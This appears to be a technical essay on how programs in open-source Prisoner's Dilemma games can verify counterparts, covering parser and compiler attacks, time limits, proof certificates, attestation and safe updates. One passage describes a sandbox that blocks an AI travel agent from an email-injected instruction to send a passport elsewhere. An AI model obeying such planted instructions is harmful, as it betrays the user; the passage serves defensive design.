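In 2013, the security firm Bluebox announced a flaw of this kind in Android. An Android app is an archive of files, and the phone checks their signatures before installing the app. If an archive contained two files with the same name, the signature checker read one and the installer used the other. An attacker could therefore add malicious code to an app without invalidating its signature. Google fixed this by rejecting archives with duplicate file names.

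The same thing can happen to M without any dishonesty. In Python 2, `3/2` equals 1, while in Python 3 it equals 1.5, so a program that compares `3/2` with 1 may cooperate in one version and defect in the other. The earlier clique test has a similar weakness if `shared_part` ends the function `other_tests` at a different point than Python does.

Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and Sergey Bratus helped found language-theoretic security, the study of such problems. Its main advice is to define the simplest possible input format and to reject any input that doesn't fit before acting on any part of it. Simplicity matters because no algorithm can decide in general whether two context-free grammars, a common way of describing programming languages, accept the same texts.

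For M, this means the format should specify the exact language version. M should parse the counterpart once and give the result to every test, including the simulation.

The conversion must also keep distinct inputs distinct. One of Coq's evaluators translated programs into another language and gave the names `α` and `__U03b1_` the same translation, which was enough to make True and False identical.

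### When the source code isn't what runs

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, argued in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that reading a program's source code can't establish what the program will do. A compiler translates source code into the machine code that actually runs, and Thompson described a compiler with two hidden changes:

1. When it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
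2. When it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these changes to the result.

The attacker can then delete the changes from the compiler's source code, because the existing compiler will put them back whenever it compiles that source. Anyone who reads the source code of the login program and the compiler will find nothing wrong. The second change relies on quining, the same trick that lets CliqueBot contain its own text.

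Altered compilers have also caused harm in practice. In 2015, developers in China downloaded a modified copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps. The modified copy secretly added malicious code to the apps they built with it.

M's developer can test a compiler with a method that David A. Wheeler called diverse double-compiling. If the compiler reproduces itself exactly when it compiles its own source code, the developer first compiles that source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the source code again. If nobody has tampered with either compiler, the final result should match the original compiler byte for byte. To escape detection, an attacker would have to plant compatible changes in both compilers.

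This protects M from its own tools, but it doesn't show that a counterpart is running the code it published. M would need attestation for that, which "Letting counterparts prove their cooperation policy" discusses.

### Running out of time

Inspecting a program can take a very long time even if nobody intends it to. In July 2019, the internet company Cloudflare added a firewall rule containing a search pattern that could take a huge number of steps to match. The matching used up the processing capacity of Cloudflare's servers, and many websites went down for 27 minutes. Cloudflare then decided to switch to a search method with a guaranteed limit on its running time.

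Proof checkers can run forever too. Carneiro gives an example, based on work by Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel, of a short Lean definition that the checker could simplify without end. Lean4Lean therefore stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls to certain functions, a limit high enough to check all of Lean's main mathematics library.

Memory needs a limit as well. A well-known type of malicious XML file is less than a kilobyte but expands to about 3 gigabytes, because its abbreviations refer to other abbreviations. The proof system Critch uses also allows abbreviations, so M should limit how much its checker expands them.

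Limiting the number of steps is better than limiting the number of seconds, because a step limit gives the same result on every machine. Until version 4.33.0, the point at which Lean's kernel gave up on a deeply nested proof varied between computers. If M's limit varied in this way, M could cooperate on one machine and defect on another, and a FairBot would have trouble proving what M would do.

M should defect if no test accepts the counterpart and a test that could still have accepted it reaches its limit, crashes or cannot read the code. Suppose 60% of encounters are with honest counterparts and 40% are with defectors that all deliberately run until M's limit. Suppose also that each second of computing lowers M's score by 0.001 points, ignoring the time M spends on honest counterparts.

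| M's limit | Honest counterparts that finish | Points gained from cooperation | Cost of slow defectors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 90% | 1.080 | 0.000 | 1.080 |
| 10 seconds | 97% | 1.164 | 0.004 | 1.160 |
| 100 seconds | 99% | 1.188 | 0.040 | 1.148 |

A limit of 10 seconds is the best of the three, but M still times out on 3% of honest counterparts and loses 0.036 points per encounter as a result. M could recover these points by cooperating after a timeout, but it would lose 0.4 points to slow defectors. Cooperating would be better only if slow defectors made up less than 3.6% of encounters. They are unlikely to stay that rare, because adding a slow calculation to DefectBot takes almost no effort.

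The organizer of a game can also reduce what a program gains by running slowly. The 2013 LessWrong tournament did this by scoring a program that ran out of time as if it had cooperated.

### The risk of adding recognizers

Suppose M has five recognizers, each with a 2% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all five recognizers are safe is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. The chance of at least one flaw is therefore

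1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

The chance that at least one recognizer is flawed would be 18.3% with ten recognizers and 33.2% with twenty. M cooperates if any recognizer accepts the counterpart, so a defector needs only one flaw to exploit M.

Flaws are not independent if recognizers share a parser, a proof library or a compiler. Suppose the five recognizers share a parser with a 1% chance of a flaw, and each also has a 1% chance of a flaw in its own code. Each recognizer still has about a 2% chance of being exploitable, but the combined risks change:

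| | Independent recognizers | Recognizers with a shared parser |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five is flawed | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| Two particular recognizers are both flawed | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| All five are flawed | About 3 in a billion | 1.0% |

Sharing the parser makes M less likely to have a flaw, because there is less code to get wrong, but it also makes a second check much less useful. If M requires two checkers to accept a proof, the chance that both are flawed is 25 times higher when they share the parser. So M's alternative recognizers can reasonably share code, but checkers meant to catch each other's mistakes should share as little as possible. M's rule of parsing the counterpart once needs an exception for the second checker. That checker should have its own parser and reject the counterpart if the two parsers disagree.

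If each of the five recognizers required two independent checks, the chance that at least one had no sound check would fall from 9.6% to about 0.2%. This assumes that an attacker can always combine two flaws, as the Collatz disproof did, but in practice many pairs won't work together.

If each recognizer runs in its own sandbox and can return only yes or no, a flaw in one can't change the others' answers or damage M's computer. But the flawed recognizer can still return a false yes, and M will then cooperate.

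A second checker also has a drawback, because M loses an honest counterpart whenever either checker fails. Suppose 60% of encounters depend on the proof test, and 35% are with defectors that would all exploit a flaw in it. With one checker, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007 points per encounter. A second, independent checker removes nearly all of this loss, but M loses 2 points for each honest counterpart that it wrongly rejects. On average, the second checker is worth adding only if it rejects fewer than about 0.6% of the honest proofs that the first accepts. A developer who can't repair M quickly might accept a higher rate, since if M's only checker were flawed, M would lose 0.35 points per encounter until someone fixed it.

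## Letting counterparts prove their cooperation policy

Until now, M has had to find its own proof that a counterpart will cooperate. The counterpart's developer could instead find a proof once and send it with the program, so M only has to check it. The result is a certificate, a statement about a program's cooperation policy with evidence a machine can check.

A brute-force search for a proof takes time exponential in the proof's length, but checking a proof means reading only one string. A checker that reads a million characters per second can check a 10,000-character proof in a hundredth of a second. A cleverer search would try far fewer strings, but it could still fail, and M would have to repeat it for every new counterpart. The counterpart's developer has to find the proof only once and probably has some idea why the program cooperates.

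### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists worked out this division of labor in the 1990s for operating systems. The kernel, the core of an operating system, has full control of the machine, so it is dangerous to run a stranger's code inside it. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed a solution called proof-carrying code:

1. The kernel's developer publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory outside code may use.
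2. The author of the outside code writes a formal proof that the code obeys the policy, and sends the code and the proof together.
3. The kernel reads the code and works out the exact statement that must be true for it to be safe.
4. The kernel checks that the attached proof proves this statement. If so, it runs the code with no further checks.

Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. Each filter's proof was checked once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran faster than those made safe by other methods, which need checks while the code runs. The main difficulty was producing the proofs.

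The method needs no cryptography because step 3 protects against tampering. If someone changes the code, the statement usually changes too, and the old proof no longer fits. If someone changes both the code and the proof, and the new proof is valid, the new code is also safe.

*Proof-Carrying Code*, a later textbook chapter by Necula, describes the approach as a general framework that extends to many properties of code. M's developer can replace the safety policy with a cooperation policy. But while a safe packet filter is safe for everybody, a program may cooperate with some counterparts and defect against others, so a cooperation certificate has to specify whom it covers.

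### What a certificate must contain

| Item | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact program, as a fingerprint of its code and its language version | A defector attaches an honest program's certificate |
| The policy | M can't tell whether cooperation is unconditional or depends on something M must do |
| The class of counterparts covered | The program cooperates with others but not with M |
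| The logic, meaning the axioms and the version of the checker | A defector adds "this program cooperates" as an axiom and proves it in one line |
| An expiry date | M keeps accepting a certificate after someone finds a flaw in the checker |

M should accept only axioms that its developer has approved. Like the kernel in step 3, it should also build the statement to be proved, using the counterpart's code, instead of accepting one from the counterpart. Otherwise a defector could attach a valid proof of a similar-looking statement.

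A certificate can also be true but useless. For example, DefectBot, which always defects, could truthfully certify that it cooperates with every Python program shorter than ten characters that plays this game, because no such programs exist. So M has to check that M itself belongs to the class of programs the certificate covers.

The expiry date makes M's action depend on the date. Suppose a counterpart simulates M just before midnight and sees M accept its certificate, but the real M runs just after midnight and rejects it. M then defects against a cooperator. The organizer of the game can prevent this by giving both programs the same date as an input. (What happens to a certificate when a program changes is a matter for "Keeping cooperation intact when either program is updated".)

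### A small example

Let E be an ε-grounded FairBot. Its developer wants to certify that E is certain to cooperate with every program X that is certain to cooperate with E. The class of programs this policy covers contains all programs, including M. The proof only has to follow E's code, which either returns C immediately or copies X's action. If X is certain to cooperate with E, that action is C, so E cooperates either way.

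M adds the following test and cooperates if it returns `True`:

```
def certificate_test(counterpart, today):
    cert = counterpart.certificate
    if cert.program != fingerprint(counterpart.code):
        return False
    if cert.expires < today:
        return False
    claim = reciprocity_claim(counterpart.code)
    return check_proof(cert.proof, claim, axioms=PA, limit=k)
```

The test is sound because if it accepts E, M is certain to cooperate with E, and the certified policy then implies that E cooperates with M. This is CIMCIC's condition, except that the counterpart supplies the proof. DefectBot can't pass. It defects even against CooperateBot, so the claim that it follows the policy is false, and a sound checker rejects every proof of that claim.

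M checks the certificate once in the real game. E simulates M at most once, and the simulated M checks the certificate again and returns C. This requires at most two short checks, whereas two simulating programs need about 200 runs on average at ε = 0.01.

E has to include its certificate when it simulates M. If E showed the simulated M only E's code, the simulated M would find no certificate and might defect. E would copy that defection while the real M accepted the certificate and cooperated, so M would get 0. To rule this out, the claim must be about what X does after reading E's code and certificate together. The proof can cover every certificate anyone might attach to E, so it doesn't have to contain its own text.

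Other conditional cooperators can't certify such a broad policy. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, and FairBot defects against cooperators that are too hard to analyze. FairBot's developer could certify the narrower policy that FairBot cooperates with every program whose cooperation with it has a short enough proof. But M then has to find such a proof about itself, which moves some of the work back to M.

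### Certificates that depend on each other

Suppose two developers both choose the rule "cooperate if the counterpart's certificate proves that it will cooperate with me". Each program then cooperates only if the other's certificate is valid, so each certificate has to prove that the other is valid. A proof that checks another proof line by line is longer than the proof it checks, and two proofs can't each be longer than the other.

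Löb's theorem doesn't help here. Its premise fails because the existence of a proof doesn't make these programs cooperate unless somebody attaches it. The theorem does apply to two FairBots, which finish quickly if both try the known proof of mutual cooperation first. If that proof is invalid, each FairBot still has to use the rest of its budget to search for another. Removing that search to save time creates a different program, for which the theorem no longer guarantees cooperation.

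Critch and colleagues illustrate the circular argument with a "cooperative affidavit", a signed document predicting that two institutions that have inspected each other will both cooperate. Staff at each institution read it, conclude that the other will cooperate, and follow their internal rule to cooperate if the other will. The document works only because both institutions already have that rule, since it doesn't enforce anything itself. Critch and colleagues conjectured that a formal proof of Löb's theorem could have the same structure, with the whole proof referring to itself, but they left this open.

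Developers can avoid the problem by certifying a policy toward certificate holders in general. Let R(P) be this claim about a program P:

If P carries a valid proof of R(P), then P cooperates with every program X that carries a valid proof of R(X).

R appears in its own definition, but this is allowed for the same reason as the sentence Ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem. If `valid(p)` checks whether the proof attached to p proves R(p), the program is short:

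```
def act(counterpart, me):
    if valid(counterpart) and valid(me):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

R is true of this program because its code does what R requires, so its developer can write the proof before any other program exists. Two developers who do this independently, even in different languages, get programs that accept each other's certificates and cooperate. Neither program searches for anything, and the argument doesn't use Löb's theorem.

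No counterpart can exploit the program as long as the checker is sound. If the program cooperates with X, both certificates are valid, so R is true of X and X cooperates too. The program must also check its own certificate. Otherwise, if its developer forgot to attach one, it would cooperate with all certificate holders, while they could defect against it.

The developers still have to agree on R, including the axioms and the maximum length of a proof, but this is a much looser standard than for developers of CliqueBots, who have to agree on an entire program. The standard also limits what M can do. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so its developer can get a certificate for it, and M must then cooperate with it to keep its own certificate. If M has a veto against CooperateBots, the veto has to come after the certificate test and apply only to programs without a valid certificate.

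### Linking the certificate to the program that runs

A proof about a program's code doesn't establish that the counterpart is running that code. Several kinds of evidence can help, but none is enough alone.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What M still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about published code | What the code will do | The checker, and that this code is running |
| Digital signature | Which key holder approved a file | The signer's honesty and competence, and that nobody stole the key |
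| Attestation | Which program is running | The hardware or service, and the program's behavior |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a claim about hidden data is true | The cryptography, and the translation of the policy into equations |

Gabbay (2026) points out in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* that a signature authenticates a message's source but can't prove that an action will meet some condition. For example, DefectBot's developer can produce a valid signature for the false statement "this program always cooperates".

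Signed descriptions of AI agents have the same limit. In the Agent2Agent protocol, for example, an agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its skills and its address, and its provider can sign the card. M could use a card to find the counterpart's certificate, and could check the signature to see whether someone had altered the card on the way. But if the card merely lists "cooperates with M" as a skill, M has only the provider's word for it.

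Attestation is evidence from hardware or a trusted service about which program is actually running. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a fingerprint of what they loaded. M can compare this with the fingerprint in the certificate. If they match, the proof applies to the running program. A processor loads machine code, so if the proof is about source code, M also needs evidence that the compiler translated that code correctly. Attestation without a proof is little evidence that the counterpart will cooperate, since a processor can attest to DefectBot too.

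A zero-knowledge proof could help when the counterpart's developer wants to keep the code secret. It shows that a claim is true without revealing the private data behind it. Gabbay's method first turns the claim into a polynomial that is zero if the claim is true and positive if it is false:

- "a equals b" becomes (a − b)².
- "P and Q" becomes the sum of their polynomials, which is zero only if both are.
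- "P or Q" becomes the product, which is zero if either is.

We can apply this to the Prisoner's Dilemma by writing 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. Let m be M's action and x the counterpart's. M avoids exploitation if M defects or the counterpart cooperates, which gives

m²(x − 1)².

This value is 1 if M cooperates and the counterpart defects, and 0 otherwise. The counterpart can then use a cryptographic proof system to prove to M that the value is 0 without revealing the rest of the calculation.

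The harder part is proving that x is the hidden program's output. Gabbay shows how to do this for a simpler calculation, raising a number to a power. To certify that 2² = 4, the prover also has to supply 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1, with each result pointing to the one it depends on. A certificate for a cooperating program would likewise have to cover every step of its run against M, which could take far more work than running the program. Hiding the program also reduces coverage, because FairBot and other programs that read code can't analyze it.

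Gabbay outlines the method and leaves questions about deployment to a full implementation. He also warns that a certificate doesn't prove that the formal policy is the right one.

### Proving one action at a time

Some programs are too complicated for anyone to prove much about them. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, deal with this by requiring proofs about an agent's actions instead of its code. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, whose software both parties verify by attestation before they sign a contract. To use a tool, the agent must supply a proof that the contract will hold throughout the operation. The Airlock works out what must be proved, checks the proof, and blocks the action if the proof fails.

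In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no recorded rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking meets the contract. When the agent requests a rating, the hotel gets a 5. An email then tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases a 300-euro payment without asking the family.

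Two rules in this design would also be useful for M. First, an agent can't get approval for a call outside the Airlock's model of the tool, because otherwise the proof would be as empty as DefectBot's promise to very short programs. Second, the proof must cover a stated number of updates that the Airlock may make while the agent is writing it, because the world may change in that time.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract could require the counterpart to play C whenever M does. M would then need to verify only the contract and the Airlock, and the counterpart could be any program. But M's developer would have to trust the Airlock's hardware and software and, in less abstract settings, its models of outside services, which might be wrong if, for example, a hotel cancels a confirmed room. The contract may also omit something important, like one Ciliberto and colleagues mention that requires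 a flight and a hotel but not matching dates.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove their guarantees for one agent under one contract and provide a version of the proofs in Lean. They leave it to future evaluations to measure how long agents take to find the proofs and whether the whole system is worth the resources it uses.

### What Lean has checked about these programs

Any certificate for a program like FairBot would depend on the theory behind it, including the bounded version of Löb's theorem. Duclaux and colleagues formalized much of this theory in Lean 4, in about two months and 159,000 lines, with about 11,000 theorems. AI agents wrote most of the code, but nobody has to trust them, because Lean's kernel checks every proof. Apart from bugs in the kernel, the main risk is a mistake in the definitions. The whole formalization depends on ten of them, including how to measure a proof's length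 and what it means for a program to take an action. It also relies on an existing library of mathematical logic.

About 96,000 of the lines support the result that the proof system can verify its own short proofs without using very long ones, which the bounded theorem requires. Critch and colleagues assumed that verifying a proof of length ℓ takes a proof of length proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their system, a polynomial in ℓ of degree 16. This is enough because the argument applies the bound only to proofs that are tiny compared with the budget. So in their system, cooperation between two FairBots with large budgets no longer depends on an unproven assumption about proof length.

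The formalization covers all 78 pairings of 12 programs, counting each program's match with its own copy. Lean has checked a definite outcome for 69 of them. For the other nine, it has checked only what would happen under each possible answer to an open question about proof length. This is the same consistency question that left some of PrudentBot's outcomes open. Logicians know that a proof of consistency up to n symbols needs at least nᶜ symbols for some positive c, but they don't know whether about n symbols are enough.

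Developers can't simply attach these theorems to their programs as certificates. Nobody has calculated the budget above which two FairBots cooperate, so the theorem doesn't establish whether they cooperate at a budget of 100,000 characters. The theorem also shows that a short proof exists in the programs' own proof system but doesn't provide that proof, so a checker for that system has nothing to check. If someone worked out the threshold, M could accept the Lean proof instead, but M would then depend on Lean's much larger kernel. The theorems are also about programs in a small language that Duclaux and colleagues defined inside Lean, so the developer of a Python program would have to prove that it behaves like the corresponding program in that language.

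## Keeping cooperation intact when either program is updated

A certificate covers one exact program, so it stops working when the developer changes a line of code. CliqueBot's comparison and M's list of accepted texts have the same problem. But developers have to update their programs to fix bugs, add recognizers and replace faulty proof checkers. If only one side has updated, two programs that used to be copies may defect against each other.

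### Backward and forward recognition

Backward recognition is possible because the developer of version 2 has the text of version 1 and can add it to version 2's list of accepted programs. Forward recognition is harder because the developer of version 1 can't list a program that nobody has written yet. Version 1 therefore needs to be released with a general rule that accepts later versions.

Backward recognition without forward recognition can let the old version exploit the new one. If version 1 is a CliqueBot and version 2 is the same program with version 1 on its list of programs to cooperate with, version 2 cooperates and gets 0, while version 1 defects and gets 4.

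This also gives developers a reason not to update, since anyone who stays on version 1 gets 4 points instead of 3 from each partner that has updated. So version 2 should list version 1 only if version 1 will accept version 2.

### What a ten-day window costs

Suppose two copies of CliqueBot update once a month, each at a random moment in the same ten-day window. The chance that the updates are more than g days apart is (1 − g/10)², so the average gap is a third of the window, or 3.3 days. The programs therefore differ for 11% of a 30-day month. During that time, each gets 1 point per encounter instead of 3, which lowers its monthly average by 0.22 points per encounter.

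In general, the programs differ L/(3T) of the time, where L is the length of the window and T is the time between updates. With weekly updates and a three-day window, they differ 14% of the time, slightly more than with the monthly updates. A developer who skips an update loses 2 points per encounter until the two programs match again.

### Six remedies

| Remedy | What the developers have to trust | Updates it survives |
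|---|---|---|
| Synchronized release | Each other's punctuality | Any update that both sides install |
| Signed version family | The holders of the signing keys | Any update that the key holders approve |
| Fixed decision module | The code that separates the module from the rest | Any update outside the module |
| Equivalence proof | The proof checker and its model of the programming language | Any update that preserves the behavior compared |
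| Attested property | The certifier and the attestation hardware | Any update that the certifier has reviewed |
| Renewed cooperation proof | The proof checker | Any update after which the developer can still prove cooperation |

For a synchronized release, both developers download version 2 in advance but keep submitting version 1 until an agreed moment. If they switch within the same hour, the average gap is 20 minutes, and the expected loss falls from 0.22 points per encounter to less than 0.001. This needs no new code in either program, but it works only between developers who are in contact, and an urgent fix has to wait for the slower developer.

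A signed version family provides forward recognition. Version 1 contains a public key and accepts any program that carries a valid signature from the matching private key:

```
def act(counterpart, me):
    if signed(counterpart, FAMILY_KEY) and signed(me, FAMILY_KEY):
        return "C"
    return other_tests(counterpart, me)
```

Any two members of the family cooperate, whatever their versions, if the key holder signs only programs that begin with this rule. The signature doesn't prove that a program begins with it. If the key holder signs a DefectBot by mistake, or a thief signs one with a stolen key, that DefectBot can exploit the whole family.

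In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) found that the update systems of the time had little or no defense against a stolen key. One of their remedies is to require signatures from several keys. If each key independently has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, a family that requires two signatures out of three has a 0.12% chance of losing control that year.

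The third remedy is the shared decision module described earlier, which lets developers change the rest of their programs freely. It doesn't help when the bug is in the module itself.

A renewed cooperation proof can be very short. Suppose version 1 cooperates with any counterpart that supplies a valid proof that it will cooperate with version 1. Version 2 can start by comparing its counterpart's text with version 1's and returning C if they match. The proof then only has to cover those two lines of code. Version 1 checks the proof and cooperates, so version 2 can safely cooperate with it. The argument isn't circular, because version 2's action depends only on version 1's text. Everything else in version 2 can change, as long as version 1's checker can still read the new code. Of the six remedies, this one requires the least trust, but it works only if version 1 already checks such proofs.

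### Proving that an update preserves behavior

Developers also need to know whether an update changes M's behavior towards everyone else. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that between 14.8% and 24.4% of post-release fixes in major operating systems were incorrect.

Regression verification is a method for proving that two versions of a program behave in the same way. Strichman and Godlin, in *Regression Verification*, proposed it as a counterpart to regression testing, in which programmers run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Their method has four steps:

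1. Merge the two versions into one program, and add the claim that their outputs are always equal.
2. Replace each function that hasn't changed with an unknown function that returns equal outputs for equal inputs, so that the checker never has to look inside it.
3. Give the merged program to an existing verification tool.
4. If the tool finds an input on which the versions differ, ask the developer whether the difference is a bug or intentional.

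No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent, so the tool will sometimes fail on equivalent programs. In a later article, also called *Regression verification*, Godlin and Strichman give three reasons why comparing two programs is still likely to be easier than verifying one. Nobody has to specify what the program should do, the problem splits naturally into smaller ones, and in most practical cases a ready-made assumption is enough to handle loops and recursive functions. This would suit M well, because most of its code is its parser and proof checker, and an update that only reorders the tests changes neither.

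An equivalence proof doesn't restore cooperation by itself. The two CliqueBots that differ by one comment are equivalent, because they return the same action on the same two input texts. They still defect against each other, since neither looks for an equivalence proof.

A partner that has version 1 on its list could also accept any program with a valid proof of equivalence to version 1. This is sound only if version 1's cooperation with that partner doesn't depend on version 1's own text, because version 2's text is different.

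Full equivalence is too strict for a bug fix, which is supposed to change the program's behavior. Charalambous and colleagues use a weaker relation, conditional equivalence, which requires the new version to match the old one only where the old one behaved correctly. For M, "correctly" could mean that M was not exploited. An update that stops M from accepting a disguised DefectBot would then pass, but one that also makes M reject FairBot would fail.

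In one system for checking program equivalence, a language model generates a partial description of what the old function does, and a verifier rejects the description if it is wrong. On EqBench-C, a public collection of program pairs, the system never reported a false equivalence, and it found nine pairs that the collection had wrongly labeled as equivalent.

The guarantee covers only inputs on which both versions finish. This is a serious gap for M, because a program that never finishes is assigned the default action, D. Even if M has a step limit and always finishes, a slower version may reach the limit and return D where the old one returned C. The developer should therefore include the step limit when comparing the two versions.

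### Attesting a property instead of a program

Ordinary attestation has the same weakness as a list of texts, because the hardware reports a fingerprint of the exact software and every patch changes that report. Sadeghi and Stüble point out in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004) that a verifier would in theory have to analyze every operating system at every patch level. In practice, it would accept a few mainstream configurations and reject the rest.

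They propose attesting a property of the software instead. One of their designs works as follows:

1. A certifier whom both sides trust examines a program and signs a statement that the program with this fingerprint has property P.
2. The counterpart's hardware checks the statement and compares its fingerprint with that of the running program.
3. If they match, the hardware signs P together with a random number that M has just sent.

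Program M can use the certifier's signed statement to verify that its counterpart has property P, but not to identify which version the counterpart is running. After an update, the certifier examines the new version and signs a new statement, and M's test stays the same. P could be the policy of cooperating with every other program that has P.

Sadeghi and Stüble apply the same idea to encrypted data that only one configuration can open. The software may transfer the key to a new configuration only if a certificate confirms that the new configuration has the same properties as the old one.

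This design tolerates more kinds of change than an equivalence proof, but M has to trust the certifier's judgment. Each new version also has no valid statement until the certifier finishes checking it. Sadeghi and Stüble thought that proof-carrying code might eventually let the hardware establish some properties without a certifier. For a program as simple as the ε-grounded FairBot, the developer can already prove the cooperation policy directly.

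### When an update is too long or too slow

Proof-based and simulation-based programs need none of these remedies when an update changes only comments, names or the programming language, because a proof concerns what the code does and a simulation runs it. FairBot can even keep cooperating after some surprising changes to its axioms. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent still cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent.

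One side can double its proof budget without telling the other, because the two budgets don't have to match. But if an update makes M longer, a FairBot with a fixed budget may no longer have room for the proof that M cooperates, in which case it defects.

Critch's solution, a budget that grows with the length of the counterpart's code, can prevent this. But his proof requires the budget to grow faster than the code, so adding one character of budget for each new character of code isn't enough.

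Simulations fail when an update makes them too slow. Suppose two copies of an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01 have a limit of 60 seconds for a whole chain of simulations, and an update increases the time per run from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

| Who has updated | Runs that fit in 60 seconds | Chains that time out |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 600 | 0.2% |
| One | 400 | 1.8% |
| Both | 300 | 4.9% |

Each chain that times out returns D, even though the update hasn't changed what the programs compute, so an equivalence proof that ignores running time would succeed.

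Other updates change behavior that affects whether partners cooperate. For example, raising ε too far makes PrudentBot stop cooperating. FairBot's proof search and the simulation both respond correctly to such changes because they analyze the current program. A stored text or an old certificate can't reflect the change, but neither matches the new version, so a partner that checks for a match won't mistake it for the old one.

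### Replacing a program after inspection

A dishonest developer can also update a program secretly by showing M a cooperative program and then running a different one. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Attestation is meant to prevent it, but an attestation report describes only the moment when the hardware produced it.

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of sensors that measure a city's energy use. An attacker installs software that reports false measurements, then restores the original software just before each scheduled check. Checking at irregular times doesn't help, because the malicious software can erase itself when a request for a check arrives.

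*Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, describes a common way to prevent an attacker from replaying an old report. Each request includes a fresh random number, which the hardware includes in its report. However, a fresh report does not show what ran an hour earlier.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues add a small hardware component that records when the program memory last changed. Software can't alter the record, and every report includes it. The verifier compares the recorded time with that of the last authorized update. If the memory has changed since then, someone has replaced the program, even if the correct one is back in place. The method also speeds up most checks, because the device doesn't have to reprocess its whole memory if nothing has changed.

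This record covers only the past, so a counterpart could still pass the check and switch to DefectBot before it acts. If the programs meet repeatedly, M will detect the switch at the next check and can stop cooperating, but in a single encounter it would detect the switch too late. The simplest protection for a single encounter is an organizer who collects both programs before the game and runs exactly those copies. Without an organizer, M would need hardware that runs the inspected program and signs the program's action together with its fingerprint.

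### Withdrawing a faulty version

Sometimes a developer has to stop other programs from accepting a version that is already in use. This is difficult when the version is signed, because the signature remains valid even after someone finds a flaw in the code. In August 2008, an attacker used Red Hat's signing system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote login. Red Hat believed the key itself was safe, but Samuel and colleagues note that there was no secure way to make users' computers stop trusting the signed packages.

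A family of programs can publish a signed list of revoked versions, so that a program M that tests for membership in the family can reject them. An attacker could hide a new list from M by resending the old one, which Samuel and colleagues call a freeze attack. The list therefore needs an expiry date. If it expires after seven days, an attacker can hide a revocation for at most seven days. But M must also stop using the family test whenever it can't get a current list, so if the expiry time is very short, M will lose honest partners during network failures.

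Someone has to sign a new list every few days, probably with a key on a computer connected to the internet. That key is easier to steal than one kept offline. Samuel and colleagues recommend separate keys for separate jobs, so that a thief who steals the key for the list can't sign new programs.

Revocation can also hurt honest partners. Suppose M has the new list and defects against version 2, while version 2 still has the old list and cooperates. Version 2 gets 0, less than it would from mutual defection. The organizer can prevent this by giving both programs the same list as an input, and both should skip the family test if either is on it.

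A related problem is rollback, in which someone brings back an old version. The Update Framework, which Samuel and colleagues designed, aims to stop attackers from tricking a computer into installing software older than a version it knows is available. In a program game, the counterpart's own developer may be the attacker. If version 1 of a family has a bug that makes it defect against long programs, a dishonest developer can submit version 1. The signature is genuine, so M cooperates and gets 0. M can reject such programs by requiring a minimum version number.

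Raising the minimum version also excludes honest partners who haven't updated, so the developer should usually announce the change in advance. If q is the share of encounters with honest partners on version 1, and r is the share with attackers who use it, then accepting version 1 is worthwhile while 2q is greater than r, ignoring running costs. The same condition applies to any unsound test. Suppose q starts at 20% and 5% of the remaining old partners update each day.

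| Attackers' share (r) | Notice to give |
|---|---|
| 2% | 58 days |
| 10% | 27 days |
| 40% or more | None |

An honest developer may also want to go back to version 1 after finding a bug in version 2. Partners that have already raised their minimum accepted version would reject version 1, so the developer should release the old code as version 3, with a new signature and new proofs.

### An update checklist

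1. Keep the exact text of every released version, and play the new version against each of them. Fix any pairing in which the new version cooperates and the old one defects.
2. Recheck every text on the new version's list, since partners may respond differently to the new code.
3. Compare the old and new versions with an equivalence checker, and explain every difference it finds.
4. Produce new certificates for the exact text that will run. Compare the lengths of the proofs with the budgets that partners have published.
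5. Measure the running time of a single run and of a full chain of simulations.
6. Give the release a new version number, and collect the required signatures from keys on separate computers.
7. Agree on a time for the switch with partners who compare exact texts, and announce when the old version will stop being acceptable.
8. Prepare the previous code as a higher-numbered release in case the update fails.
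9. After the switch, record how often each partner's version cooperates. A sudden drop for one version probably means that a test or time limit no longer works for it.

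## Supporting counterparts that are neural networks

A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large network has billions of them. Even if M can read every weight, its usual tests reveal little about whether the network will cooperate. A developer who wants M to cooperate with networks must either get them to act through something easier to check or rely on weaker evidence and accept some exploitation.

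### Why the usual tests fail

Exact matching fails after any retraining, because even one more training step changes the weights. It can also fail when two networks compute the same function, because reordering the units in a hidden layer rearranges the weights without changing the network's output. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that networks trained from different random starting points can behave alike and still have very different weights.

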